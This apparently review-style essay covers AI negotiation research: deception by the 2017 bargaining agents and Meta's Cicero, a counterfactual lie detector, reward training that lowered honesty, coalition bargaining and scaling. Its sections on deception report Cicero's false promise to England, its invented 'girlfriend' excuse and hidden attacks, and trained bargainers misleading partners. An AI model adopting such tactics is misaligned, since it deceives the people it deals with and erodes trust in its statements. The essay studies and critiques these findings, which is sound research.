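Lewis and colleagues claim that their agents "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". In their example, an agent and a person divide four books, two hats and a ball. The agent gets 5 points for each hat and nothing for the books or the ball. The person gets 1 point for each book, 2 for each hat and 2 for the ball.

The agent opened by offering the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball would not give them anything. The agent then asked for only the hats, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 out of 10 and the person scored 6.

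Lewis and colleagues interpret the opening as feigned interest in the books, which let the agent appear to compromise later by giving them up. Asking for four books could give the false impression that the agent wanted them, but the agent said nothing false. The only false claim in the conversation came from the person, who did value the ball.

It is also unclear whether the feint helped the agent. The final deal has a Nash product of 10 × 6 = 60. If the agent had given up one hat as well, the scores would have been 5 and 8, with a product of only 40. This deal was therefore a natural compromise, and the agent might have got it by asking for the hats straight away. The person may have been readier to accept after turning down a worse offer, but showing that would take more than one conversation, such as many replays of the same negotiation with an honest opening.

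The opening has a simpler explanation than deception. The agent lost nothing by asking for books it didn't value, and offering one item in return for the rest is an ordinary way to start haggling. Reward training credits everything the agent said in a successful dialogue, including a demand that contributed nothing to the score. Neither this training nor the rollouts the agent also used require it to work out what its partner believes. The network that simulated the partner's replies had no separate part for tracking what the partner thought the agent wanted.

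Lewis and colleagues argue that the agent's deception was not purely copied, because people in the training dialogues were generally honest and a network that only imitated them would rarely produce a deceptive message. If so, the pursuit of reward must have made such messages more common. But they report only "numerous cases" of feigned interest, with no counts for people, the imitation model or the agent. Counting how often each one asks for worthless items and later concedes them would show whether reward training or rollouts made the tactic more frequent.

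### Cicero, a program meant to be honest

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays Diplomacy with people and negotiates in English. It plans its moves with networks trained by reinforcement learning to predict what players will do and how well each will fare. A language model trained on human games writes several messages to fit the plan, and filters discard the unsuitable ones.

According to Park and colleagues, Meta's researchers trained Cicero on a subset of human messages that they considered truthful. They also trained it to write messages that matched the moves it expected to make. Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful", and Mike Lewis, who had led the 2017 bargaining study, said that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Cicero could still break a promise without having lied if it had planned to keep the promise but later found a better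 move.

Park and colleagues searched transcripts of Cicero's games and found one case that a later change of plan can't easily explain. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. The plan with Germany came before the promise to England, so Cicero did not make the promise sincerely and then change its plan.

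Some of their other examples are broken promises that Cicero may have meant to keep. It agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. In another example, after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false, but it was not about a move in the game, so training Cicero to match its messages to its moves could not have prevented it.

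The promise to England is the strongest of these examples, though Park and colleagues inferred Cicero's plan from the order of its messages without examining the plan itself. The promise also applied only if somebody else invaded, and training that ties messages to the moves Cicero expects to make could easily fail to cover a promise about a situation that may never arise. The example therefore shows that Meta's precautions failed, but not that Cicero learned from reward to make false promises.

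Park and colleagues also say that deception helped Cicero win this game, which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. They do not compare this game with games in which Cicero was honest, so its tactical skill could explain the win equally well.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) supports that possibility. The researchers had people play about two dozen games with Cicero and concluded that it won through strategy but struggled to deceive or persuade. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' description of Cicero as "an expert liar", although it doesn't explain away the messages that Park and colleagues quote.

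### Silence, excuses and a false friend

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections by Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped to develop Cicero. His account suggests that Cicero misled people in ways that its honesty training did not address.

Zijlstra recalls that Cicero often stopped writing to a player it was about to attack. It generated messages that were honest about its plan, but a filter discarded every message that would hurt its position, which left nothing to send. Together, these steps concealed its attacks, though neither was designed to. This could be deception under definitions that include silence, but it resulted from how Cicero's designers combined the two steps.

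In the next round, Cicero would often apologise and say that it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often believed this and continued to cooperate, as long as Cicero did not use the excuse on them repeatedly. By this account, the false excuse helped Cicero keep an advantage it might have lost without it, which is better evidence of profitable deception than the feigned interest in books. But Zijlstra thinks Cicero picked up the excuse from human players, who often say something similar after a silence.

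Zijlstra co-wrote the paper that introduced Cicero, so he is not an independent witness. He relies on memory, and neither he nor Park and colleagues report how many times Cicero misled people.

Moves can mislead as well as words. Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, another Meta program, in a version of Diplomacy without messages. He played Austria and the program played Italy. It entered one of his home centres, then repeatedly supported his units when this had no tactical use, which he took as an offer of alliance. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, the program launched a crippling attack. His memory of one game isn't enough to show whether the program made the friendly moves to lower his guard or attacked only because he had become an easy target.

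### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

The networks that Cicero used for planning can also help people spot deception. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these networks to compare what would happen if each player kept or changed its plans.

Suppose that one player asks another to make the moves a′ and promises to make the moves b′ in return. Without this proposal, the recipient would have made the moves a. The proposer may secretly intend to make the moves b. If V is the recipient's estimated future reward and W is the proposer's, the three signs of a deceptive proposal are

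Bait = V(a′, b′) − V(a, b′)

Switch = V(a′, b′) − V(a′, b)

Edge = W(a′, b) − W(a, b)

Bait is how much the recipient gains by accepting if the proposer keeps its promise. Switch is how much the recipient loses by accepting if the proposer breaks the promise. Edge is how much a proposer that intends to break the promise gains from the recipient's acceptance.

Suppose Italy promises France that it will attack Munich. If France goes along and Italy keeps its word, France can expect a reward of 0.30, compared with 0.22 under its own plan, so the bait is 0.08. If Italy breaks its word, France's expected reward falls from 0.30 to 0.12, so the switch is 0.18. When Italy breaks its word, it can expect 0.28 if France goes along and 0.20 if France doesn't, so the edge is 0.08. The proposal is tempting for France but dangerous to accept, and Italy would gain from betrayal.

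Honest proposals can have the same pattern, because allies often have to leave themselves exposed. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore do not treat any of these values as proof of a lie. They convert the message into formal orders, calculate the three values, and feed them into a small neural network with the message text. They trained this network on messages from twelve games between people who had marked their own lies, so the labels record what the senders knew to be false rather than what observers guessed.

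The researchers tested the method on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. They compared it with two versions of a method that used Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter language model. In one, Llama classified each message directly, given the moves Cicero predicted for the sender. In the other, it counted how many promised moves differed from the predicted ones.

| Detector | Flagged messages that were lies | Lies detected |
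|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual method | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Counterfactual method with orders extracted by people | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, direct judgement | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparison of moves | 14.7% | 6.5% |

The counterfactual method found 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm. Llama's direct judgement found more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages. Only 9.5% of the flagged messages were lies, hardly better than the 8% that random flagging would produce.

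The method detects opportunities to gain by deception, whether or not a player takes them. In the single false alarm, Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise. Most of the lies the method missed contained no moves that the program could extract. Only 286 of the 842 lies in the full set of games concerned moves, according to a rough keyword sort. The method therefore offers little protection against false excuses like Cicero's.

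Wongkamjan and colleagues also applied the method to a sample from Meta's much larger collection of games, which includes messages from both people and Cicero. The method flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers judged 72.7% of those to be deceptive. The reviewers compared promises with the orders that players later submitted, so they may have counted some sincere promises that the sender later abandoned. The reported accuracy combines Cicero's messages with people's, so it can't be used to determine how often Cicero deceived anyone.

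### Does reward training make bargainers less honest?

Language models make misleading claims in negotiations even without reward training. When the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained haggled over the cologne, both it and the untrained seller misstated their limits. Liu and colleagues did not count false claims during training, so their results don't show whether the buyer made more of them after training.

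Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured a change in honesty. A buyer and a seller haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap for several rounds. In each round, both submitted a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint between the two.

In some negotiations, only one side knew the other's limit. GPT-5.2, which saw both limits, then rated how honest the informed side had been about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being fully helpful even against its own interest.

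The researchers first tested five models that they had not trained to bargain, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The informed side's average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26. The informed side took less than half of the available surplus with every model, whether it was the buyer or the seller. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took only 29% as a seller that knew the buyer's limit. Economic theory predicts that the informed side should do better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that it conceded towards the other side's ambitious opening offers. They did not test what it would have earned without its claims, so the claims may still have helped somewhat.

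The researchers then trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the agent's share of the surplus as the reward, with no term for honesty. They trained one model only as a buyer and another only as a seller, each against a fixed, untrained partner. They did this with two learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates differently.

Trained buyers lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and their honesty score fell by 0.35. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the algorithm, and their honesty score fell by up to 0.72. In the most extreme case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money.

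Results were less uniform when one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers' honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. Buyers' honesty fell by 0.12 with CISPO but did not change measurably with GRPO. Training also reduced the two sides' combined gains, by up to 14% of the surplus when only one side knew the other's limit.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that rewarding profit alone can make bargainers less honest, but they don't show how many more false claims the models made. The average score can fall because a model lies more often, or because it makes misleading statements where it used to say nothing. In one example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the messages before and after training are almost equally bland, and only the offers have become more extreme. The judge saw the offers too, so some of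 the lower scores may reflect harder bargaining. The experimenters knew every limit, so they could have checked this by counting statements that contradicted those limits.

The experiments also don't show how much of the profit comes from misleading claims and how much from tougher offers. To find out, researchers would need to compare trained agents that make the same offers with and without those claims. *PieArena* (2026) offers only indirect evidence, from 3,270 negotiations. A side that told one more lie per message than its counterpart received a share of the gains about 3.2 percentage points larger, but a typical difference in lying corresponded to only about 1.9 points. Agents that lie more may also make tougher demands, so even this small advantage may not come from the lies.

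### Does rewarding honesty lower the value of a deal?

Designers could counter the incentive to mislead by adding honesty to the reward. Abdulhai and colleagues tried this with a measure of how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth. If φ lists the true features of the thing under discussion, b₀ and b₁ are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and the speaker sends n messages, the measure is

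(‖φ − b₁‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n

where ‖ ‖ adds up the differences over all features. Suppose a house has no garage, so the true value of that feature is 0. A buyer first thinks there is a 50% chance of a garage and, after three vague remarks about excellent parking, an 80% chance. The measure rises by 0.3 / 3 = 0.1, even though no remark was strictly false. It says nothing about intent, and it relies on another language model to estimate what the listener believes. Still, it matched human judgements of deception better than the four other measures that the researchers tried, with a correlation of 0.79.

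The researchers then trained Llama 3 with eight billion parameters to act as a seller persuading a buyer to come to a house showing. They compared several training methods. KTO learns from examples labelled good or bad, while PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that, like GRPO, limits the size of each update. The last column shows the measure of misled beliefs, rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Training | Task reward | Misled beliefs |
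|---|---|---|
| General instruction training only | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of selected dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO for task reward and honesty | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO with a penalty for misleading the buyer | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO with the penalty reduced the measure by 77.6% compared with general instruction training. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant loss in performance, but the task reward was about a quarter lower. The penalty may not be the cause, since KTO for task reward alone also scored only 0.40, and adding honesty to it changed the score by just 0.01. A fair test would need a PPO agent trained in the same way without the penalty, which the published comparison doesn't include.

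The task was also much simpler than a negotiation over price, because the seller only had to persuade the buyer to visit. The researchers used the game of books, hats and balls to measure deception in existing models, but did not train honest agents to play it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recommended rewards or constraints that discourage deception, but did not test any. So neither study measured whether rewarding honesty lowers the value of an agent's deals.

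How much an agent loses by being honest would probably depend on what the reward counts as honest. If a buyer has to reveal that its budget is $60, a tough seller has a reason to demand nearly all of it. But if the reward only penalises false claims, the buyer can keep its budget private, open with a low offer and refuse bad prices without lying.

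## How do several agents choose partners and divide the gains?

When three or more agents negotiate, some can make a deal that excludes another, so an agent's share depends on what the others could gain without it. In small games with binding agreements, learning agents have divided rewards roughly according to this bargaining power. Agents that learned separately, without binding agreements, failed to form alliances that would have benefited them.

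### How an agent gets left out

*Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies three delivery companies that can save money by serving some of each other's customers. In its example, a single delivery earns 1, and all three companies together save 0.88. Companies 1 and 2 would save 0.76 without company 3, companies 1 and 3 would save 0.24 without company 2, and companies 2 and 3 would save only 0.01 without company 1.

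If all three companies cooperate and share equally, each gets 0.29. Companies 1 and 2 do better by excluding company 3 and taking 0.38 each. But all three together would save 0.12 more than that pair, so company 3 can rejoin by accepting a smaller share. If it asks for 0.10, the other two have 0.78 to share, slightly more than without it. It can't demand much more, because no other deal open to it saves more than 0.24.

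### Measuring bargaining power

A weighted voting game is a simple model of this problem. Each agent has a weight, and a team succeeds if its combined weight reaches a fixed quota. The first successful team to agree receives a reward and divides it among its members, while everyone else gets nothing.

An agent's weight can be a poor guide to its power. Bachrach and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can govern together, so the small party is as useful a partner as either large one.

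The Shapley value measures how often a team needs an agent in order to succeed. Suppose the agents join a team one at a time in random order. The agent whose arrival first brings the team up to the quota is called pivotal, and its Shapley value is the share of all orders in which it is pivotal. For n agents, this is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(agents before i, plus i) − v(agents before i)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders, and v is 1 for a team that reaches the quota and 0 for one that doesn't. The same formula works when v is an amount, such as the delivery companies' savings.

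Lloyd Shapley's formula for dividing the gains is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions. Agents that add the same value to every team get equal shares, and an agent that never adds anything gets nothing. When two games are combined, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

Bachrach and colleagues illustrate one of their games with five agents of weights 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a quota of 15. Any three of these agents can meet the quota, but only four pairs can. Counting the 120 possible orders of the agents gives these values.

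| Weight | Share of total weight | Partners it can succeed with alone | Orders in which it is pivotal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | none | 8 | 4/60, or 6.7% |
| 6 | 17.1% | 9 | 18 | 9/60, or 15.0% |
| 7 | 20.0% | 8, 9 | 28 | 14/60, or 23.3% |
| 8 | 22.9% | 7, 9 | 28 | 14/60, or 23.3% |
| 9 | 25.7% | 6, 7, 8 | 38 | 19/60, or 31.7% |

The weakest agent is pivotal only when it arrives third, after the agents with weights 6 and 7 or those with weights 6 and 8, so it has less than half the power its weight suggests. The agents with weights 7 and 8 have equal power, because replacing one with the other never changes whether a team succeeds.

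### Two ways to form a team

Bachrach and colleagues trained agents on weighted voting games under two protocols. In both, every agent could see all the weights and the quota, and the environment enforced the final agreement.

In Propose-Accept, the software randomly picks one agent to propose a team and how to split the reward among its members in whole units. If every member accepts, the game ends and each gets the proposed share. If anyone refuses, the game ends with a fixed probability, and nobody gets anything. Otherwise, the software randomly picks a new proposer and the game continues.

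In Team Patches, agents move around a 15-by-15 grid with several coloured patches. Each agent sets a demand, which is the smallest share of the reward it will accept. A team forms when the combined weights of the agents on one patch reach the quota and their demands don't exceed the reward. In one example with a reward of 7, the agents with weights 7 and 8 stand on the red patch and demand 3 and 4, so they form a team. The agents with weights 6 and 9 also reach the quota on the blue patch, but they demand 4 each, which adds up to more than the reward. If no team has formed after 100 steps, every agent gets nothing.

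Each game had five agents and a quota of 15. The researchers drew the weights from a bell curve centred on 6 and left out sets in which all agents had equal power. They trained the agents for 500,000 games on 150 sets of weights and tested them on 50 others. Each agent learned independently from its own reward, without human examples.

### How the learners compared with hand-written bots

The researchers tested the Propose-Accept agents against two kinds of hand-written bot. One kind picks a random team that includes the bot and reaches the quota, then proposes to divide the reward in proportion to the members' weights. When another agent makes an offer, the bot compares it with the share it would have proposed for itself. It accepts an equal offer half the time, and an offer that is higher by a fifth of the whole reward about 73% of the time. The other kind works the same way but uses Shapley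 values instead of weights.

Bachrach and colleagues had groups of five learners play the same games as groups of four learners and one bot. They compared the bot's average reward with that of a learner holding the same weight in the all-learner group.

| Agent | Average share of the reward |
|---|---|
| Learner | 0.203 |
| Bot using Shapley values | 0.185 |
| Bot using weights | 0.178 |

They say that the learner earned 10% more than the bot using weights, but these figures give 14%. The learner's figure of 0.203 is also too high to be a simple average, because five agents that divide one reward can't average more than 0.2 each, and any game that ends without agreement lowers the average. It must come from some other kind of average or from an error, and the paper doesn't explain it. If the true average was 0.2, the learners' lead would shrink to about 12% over one bot and 8% over the other.

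The bots were also weak opponents. They chose their teams at random and refused half the offers that matched the share they calculated as fair. The four learners trained alongside the bot, so they could adapt to this behavior. When the researchers trained learners with the bot that used weights and then tested them with the one that used Shapley values, the bot's share rose slightly, from 0.185 to 0.188. Bachrach and colleagues conclude only that their agents negotiate sensibly, and accept that a carefully designed bot might beat these agents.

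### Close to the Shapley value, but more equal

To see how the learners divided rewards, the researchers compared each agent's average winnings with its Shapley value in 20 sets of weights. The two were close in most cases under both protocols. They match only on average, because in any single game the agents outside the winning team get nothing.

When power was very unequal, strong agents still earned more than weak ones, but by less than their Shapley values predicted. Earnings were closer to Shapley values when the researchers used weights that varied less. This is weaker evidence than it seems that agents earn according to their Shapley values, because most of those values were then near 0.2, and agents that earned equal amounts on average would also have matched them.

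Bachrach and colleagues attribute the more equal division to the way the agents learned, after testing two other explanations. A smaller network trained on correct answers learned to predict Shapley values accurately for new sets of weights, which suggests that the agents' networks were not too small to calculate bargaining power. Agents that were given everyone's Shapley values still divided the reward much as before, so a failure to learn to calculate their power does not seem to explain the division either. Each agent was learning to maximise its own reward, not to divide rewards fairly, while the others kept changing.

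The rules of Propose-Accept could also have made the division more equal, because every agent is equally likely to be the proposer, whatever its weight. Suppose the reward is 20, the quota is 5, and the agents have weights 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. With only one round, any agent will accept an offer of 1 because refusing leaves it with 0. Every proposer can form a team of three, so it gives its two partners 1 each and keeps 18. On average, a heavy agent then gets 22% of the reward and a light one about 19%, although their Shapley values are 30% and 13%.

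With more rounds, agents can refuse a poor offer and wait. For a version with ten rounds, Bachrach and colleagues calculate that strong agents would earn 31.5% and weak agents 12.4% in a Nash equilibrium, much closer to the Shapley values. In the game the learners played, a refusal could end the negotiation. The more likely that was, the more the game resembled the single-round version, which would help explain why weak agents earned nearly as much as strong ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers describe the same pattern in Team Patches, which has no proposer.

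The Shapley value also doesn't depend on where the agents are. In another Team Patches experiment, the researchers varied the distance between the heaviest agent's starting point and the nearest patch, keeping its weight and Shapley value the same. When this agent started closer than the others, it could begin negotiating first and earned a large share. When it started further away, the others had time to form a team without it, and its share fell sharply.

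### Bargaining without knowing what a team is worth

The agents in these games could work out from the weights which teams would succeed, but the delivery companies in Mak and colleagues' experiments saw only the locations of depots and customers, so they had to estimate how much each team would save. The companies' networks first learned from one million examples to predict a team's results, and then learned from reward whom to approach, what to offer and when to accept.

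Mak and colleagues report that the resulting agreements correlated well with the Shapley value. They also tested a different prediction from theory, that companies will share equally within whichever team forms. In the example above, the Shapley values are 0.46, 0.34 and 0.08, while an equal split between companies 1 and 2 gives 0.38, 0.38 and 0. A good correlation across many cases therefore doesn't guarantee that the company with the least power gets its Shapley value.

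Designers can also build the standard in. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) has language-model agents estimate each other's contributions and bargain over payments based on them.

### Why separate learners fail to form alliances

Two players in a three-player game can gain together at the third's expense, unlike the two opponents in Littman's soccer game. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied whether reinforcement-learning agents would discover such alliances.

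In their Matching game, three players each choose left or right and share a reward of 1. If all choose the same action, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, the player who chose differently gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose the third player always chooses left. The other two, A and B, then face these payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses left | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0 |
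| A chooses right | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

A and B would do best as a pair by both choosing right. But A never gains by choosing right instead of left. If B chooses right, A gets 1/2 either way, and if B chooses left, A loses 1/3 by choosing right. The same is true for B. Learners moved towards both choosing left unless they started at the alliance, where both choose right.

Odd One Out reverses the rule, so a player who chooses differently from the other two takes the whole reward. If the third player always chooses left, A and B each learn to choose right to be the odd one out. Once both do so, the third player wins instead. A and B could have averaged 3/8 each by choosing left three quarters of the time, or 1/2 each by taking turns to win.

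Hughes and colleagues define an alliance dilemma as a situation in which two players would gain by cooperating against a third whose policy is fixed, but each is tempted to defect or afraid that its partner will. They generated 1,000 symmetrical games with three players and two actions, and 54% contained an alliance dilemma for at least one policy of the third player. That share applies only to these very small games, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to a few contrived examples.

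The same failure occurred in a longer game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips of its own colour and on each turn must give one to another player or throw it away. The player with the most chips at the end wins a reward of 1, and players who tie for the lead share it. Two players that exchange chips can earn 1/2 each. But a player that gives a chip to a rival helps that rival and can't make it give a chip back. Three independent learners soon threw away all their chips and earned 1/3 each.

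The researchers then replaced one learner with a bot that copied another learner's actions. The copied learner began to give the bot chips, and the two shared the reward. A reinforcement learner could therefore discover the value of exchange when a partner reliably returned its gifts, but three learners didn't develop this behaviour on their own.

### What contracts change

Hughes and colleagues next let agents sign contracts. At each step, an agent could propose a contract by naming a partner, an action for that partner and an action for itself. If two agents proposed the same contract, the environment made them carry it out. Agents learned from the game's reward which contracts to propose and how to play.

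When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two learned to exchange chips and left the third with nothing. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, so rewards fluctuated during training, and they threw away fewer chips.

In 50 test games, agents that signed more contracts also collected more chips. This is weak evidence that signing contracts is a good strategy, because a contract to exchange chips delivers a chip automatically. Hughes and colleagues compare the flow of chips to economic production but call their game, Gifting, only a toy model. The reward in Gifting is always 1, so contracts could only change who received it, whereas contracts in the Cleanup and Harvest games of Christoffersen and colleagues could raise the total reward.

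In another version, agents could break their contracts. An agent that didn't take the promised action within six steps received a penalty of 1, equal to the whole prize. It could avoid this penalty by keeping its contracts or by never signing any. Agents that still act at random break many contracts, so they would learn to stop signing contracts before they learned to keep them.

To prevent this, the researchers made the agents propose randomly chosen contracts with a probability of at least one half during training. Christoffersen and colleagues later used imposed contracts for a similar purpose. The agents in Gifting first signed contracts to throw chips away, then discovered contracts to exchange them. Eventually, two agents would form an alliance and earn 1/2 each, while the third got nothing. The agents gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because partners didn't always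 keep their promises.

### Keeping several partners available

Language models can negotiate alliances without learning to do so from scratch. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prompted existing models, without training them with rewards, to play a four-player conquest game similar to the board game Risk. Each player has to capture two secretly assigned regions and sees only the territories it holds or borders. Once per turn, it can negotiate privately with one opponent, but nothing enforces their agreements.

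The models won 22.2% of games under the normal rules. An agent told to deal with only one opponent won 16.7%, and one that couldn't negotiate at all won 12.3%. Negotiating seems to help, and a choice of partners may help further. The evidence for the second effect is weaker. If the researchers played one game from each of their 162 starting positions, the difference between 22.2% and 16.7% is only nine wins.

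People playing against three models won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the models from the same starting positions. People negotiated with an average of 1.94 opponents, compared with 1.60 for the models, and were more willing to attack those they had negotiated with. They also promised to send troops to an opponent 0.06 times per deal, compared with 0.38 for the models. Prompting the models to seek more support from opponents raised the models' win rate to 30.9%, and prompting them to make more self-serving offers had the same effect. The models could therefore bargain harder than they did by default, but these results don't show whether they would learn to do so from reward.

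## How does agreement change as the number of agents grows?

Agreement usually gets harder in larger groups, because there are more joint actions to choose from and more agents that can refuse. How much harder depends on the protocol and on whether the agents adjust to each other. In some tasks, larger groups of language models agreed less often, while in others, populations of thousands settled on a shared convention. For negotiators trained by reinforcement learning, the clearest measurements cover at most ten agents.

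### Four quantities that grow at different rates

The table compares groups of two, seven (as in Diplomacy) and 27 agents. It assumes each agent has three possible actions and accepts a proposal with probability 0.9.

| Quantity | Formula | 2 agents | 7 agents | 27 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint actions | 3ⁿ | 9 | 2,187 | 7.6 trillion |
| Pairs of agents | n(n − 1)/2 | 1 | 21 | 351 |
| Coalitions | 2ⁿ − 1 | 3 | 127 | 134,217,727 |
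| Chance that all accept | 0.9ⁿ | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

As agents are added, the number of pairs grows slowly enough for every agent to talk to every other, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially, so 27 agents can't compare them one by one. Coalitions matter when some agents can make a deal without the rest. This happens in the team-formation games with five agents, which allow 31 coalitions, counting each single agent as one.

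The last row assumes that the agents decide independently, which is often wrong. If all 27 agents are copies of one model and see the same information, they may all accept or all refuse, and the chance of unanimous consent could stay near 0.9. Agents can also learn to propose what others will accept. When Zhu and colleagues required unanimous commitment, groups of ten accepted 99.1% of proposals. Ten independent agents that each accepted with probability 0.9 would all accept only 35% of the time.

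### Protocols that keep the numbers down

A pairwise deal needs the consent of only two agents. If each of 27 agents sends a proposal to every other, there are 27 × 26 = 702 proposals, which software can easily handle. But pairwise deals can miss gains that depend on more agents taking part. Suppose each contribution takes 1 from the contributor and gives everyone in the group, including the contributor, 0.4. If only two agents contribute, each receives 0.8 and loses 0.2 overall, so a pair has no reason to start unless they expect others to follow. With three contributors, each gains 0.2 overall, and with seven, each gains 1.8.

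A majority rule removes the need for everyone's consent. If 27 agents each accept independently with probability 0.9, the chance that at least two thirds accept is above 99.9%. However, a binding decision can leave outvoted agents worse off than no agreement would, and they may have no reason to carry out a decision that isn't binding.

With a single proposer, n agents exchange one proposal and n − 1 answers. The others can't propose terms, and the proposer may keep most of the gain, as in Christoffersen and colleagues' theory of contracts. One refusal can still block the deal if the protocol requires everyone to accept.

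A mediator recommends one action to each agent, so n agents need only n recommendations. Zhu and colleagues describe mediators that seek to maximize total reward but leave self-interested agents free to ignore their advice. Such a mediator still has to choose among exponentially many joint actions, and it needs information on how each one affects every agent. Zhu and colleagues add that it may be ineffective when the group's interests conflict strongly with those of its members.

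### Negotiating regions in a climate model

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, a model of the world's economy and climate in which n regions negotiate. Each region is an agent trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, typically five years long, it decides how much to save, how far to cut emissions, and what to trade. Its reward depends on how much its population consumes. A region pays for its own emission cuts, but every region benefits from less warming.

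In the pairwise protocol, each region makes a proposal to every other region, so n regions make n(n − 1) proposals. A proposal names a minimum rate of emission cuts for each of the two regions. If a region has several deals, it must meet the highest rate it has agreed to, so its deals can't contradict each other. The simulation makes the deals binding by removing lower rates from that region's possible actions.

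Temperatures rose less with this protocol than without negotiation, on average over 100 simulations. This doesn't show that the regions learned to bargain well, because a deal can only raise a region's minimum rate. Suppose that n regions propose random rates between 0 and 100%, and that half of the proposals involving each region are accepted, which gives it n − 1 deals. The highest rate each region has agreed to then averages (n − 1)/n, which is 50% for two regions, 86% for seven and 96% for 27. More regions could therefore lead to larger cuts even if none of them had learned anything.

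Zhang and colleagues also describe climate clubs. In one version, a single randomly chosen region proposes a minimum rate of emission cuts and a minimum tariff that members will charge on imports from non-members. The other regions may join or stay out, so no single refusal can block the club, and the tariff makes staying out expensive. But all members have to accept the same terms, and Zhang and colleagues point out that effective cooperation often requires treating countries differently, for example according to their past emissions.

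*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* studies pairwise promises that regions can break. Four identical agents negotiate every year from 2016 to 2085, and each learns its own policy. To measure the incentive to free-ride, the researchers started with a fixed plan in which all four make the same effort, then reduced one agent's effort. Rewards are negative because they count only costs and climate damage.

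| Climate damage | Each agent under equal effort | Deviator | Each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −12.40 | −12.27 | −12.45 |
| Medium | −21.78 | −21.69 | −21.87 |
| High | −47.71 | −47.42 | −48.12 |

At medium damage, the deviator gains 0.09, or about 0.4% of its total cost, and each of the other agents loses the same amount. Although the gain is small, agents trained with non-binding agreements still did worse as a group than the equal-effort plan. Their combined reward ranged from −89.50 to −88.15 across three training runs, compared with −87.12 for the plan.

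Penalties for breaking promises improved the result. With a low penalty, the combined reward rose to between −85.86 and −85.10, although agents still broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments. A medium penalty stopped the violations. With a high penalty, agents avoided ambitious promises, and the combined reward fell to −88.53 in the worst run. Peak warming hardly changed, however, so making fewer promises did not clearly reduce the agents' effort.

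The study used four agents throughout, so it can't show how the incentive to free-ride depends on group size. In the public goods game of Tang and colleagues, contributions are tripled and split equally among n agents, so an agent gets back 3/n of each unit it contributes. That is 0.6 with five agents but only 0.11 with 27. A larger group also has more members who can punish free-riders. With 27 agents, an agent would do better by contributing if each of the others imposed a penalty above 0.034 for each unit it kept, compared with 0.1 in a group of five.

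### Language models that have to agree on a number

Several experiments vary the group size, but most use language models that the researchers only prompted. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50 and no reason to prefer any number. In every round, the agents announced and justified a number, read the others' messages, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded only if all agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

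Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. If the agents had acted independently, groups of 16 would have succeeded in only about 5% of runs (0.466⁴). They probably did much better than that because the agents could see each other's numbers and move towards them.

The choice of model mattered more than the size of the group. Across all group sizes, the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of runs, while the version with 8 billion succeeded in 15.8%. These runs had no saboteurs, but the larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention them to 59.1% when it included a warning that there might be some. Most failed runs ended because the group ran out of time.

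The agents' connections can matter as much as their number. In a task from *AgentsNet* (2025), agents that can talk only to their neighbours in a network must all choose 0 or all choose 1. Information takes 26 rounds to get from one end of a line of 27 agents to the other, but only one round if all the agents are directly connected.

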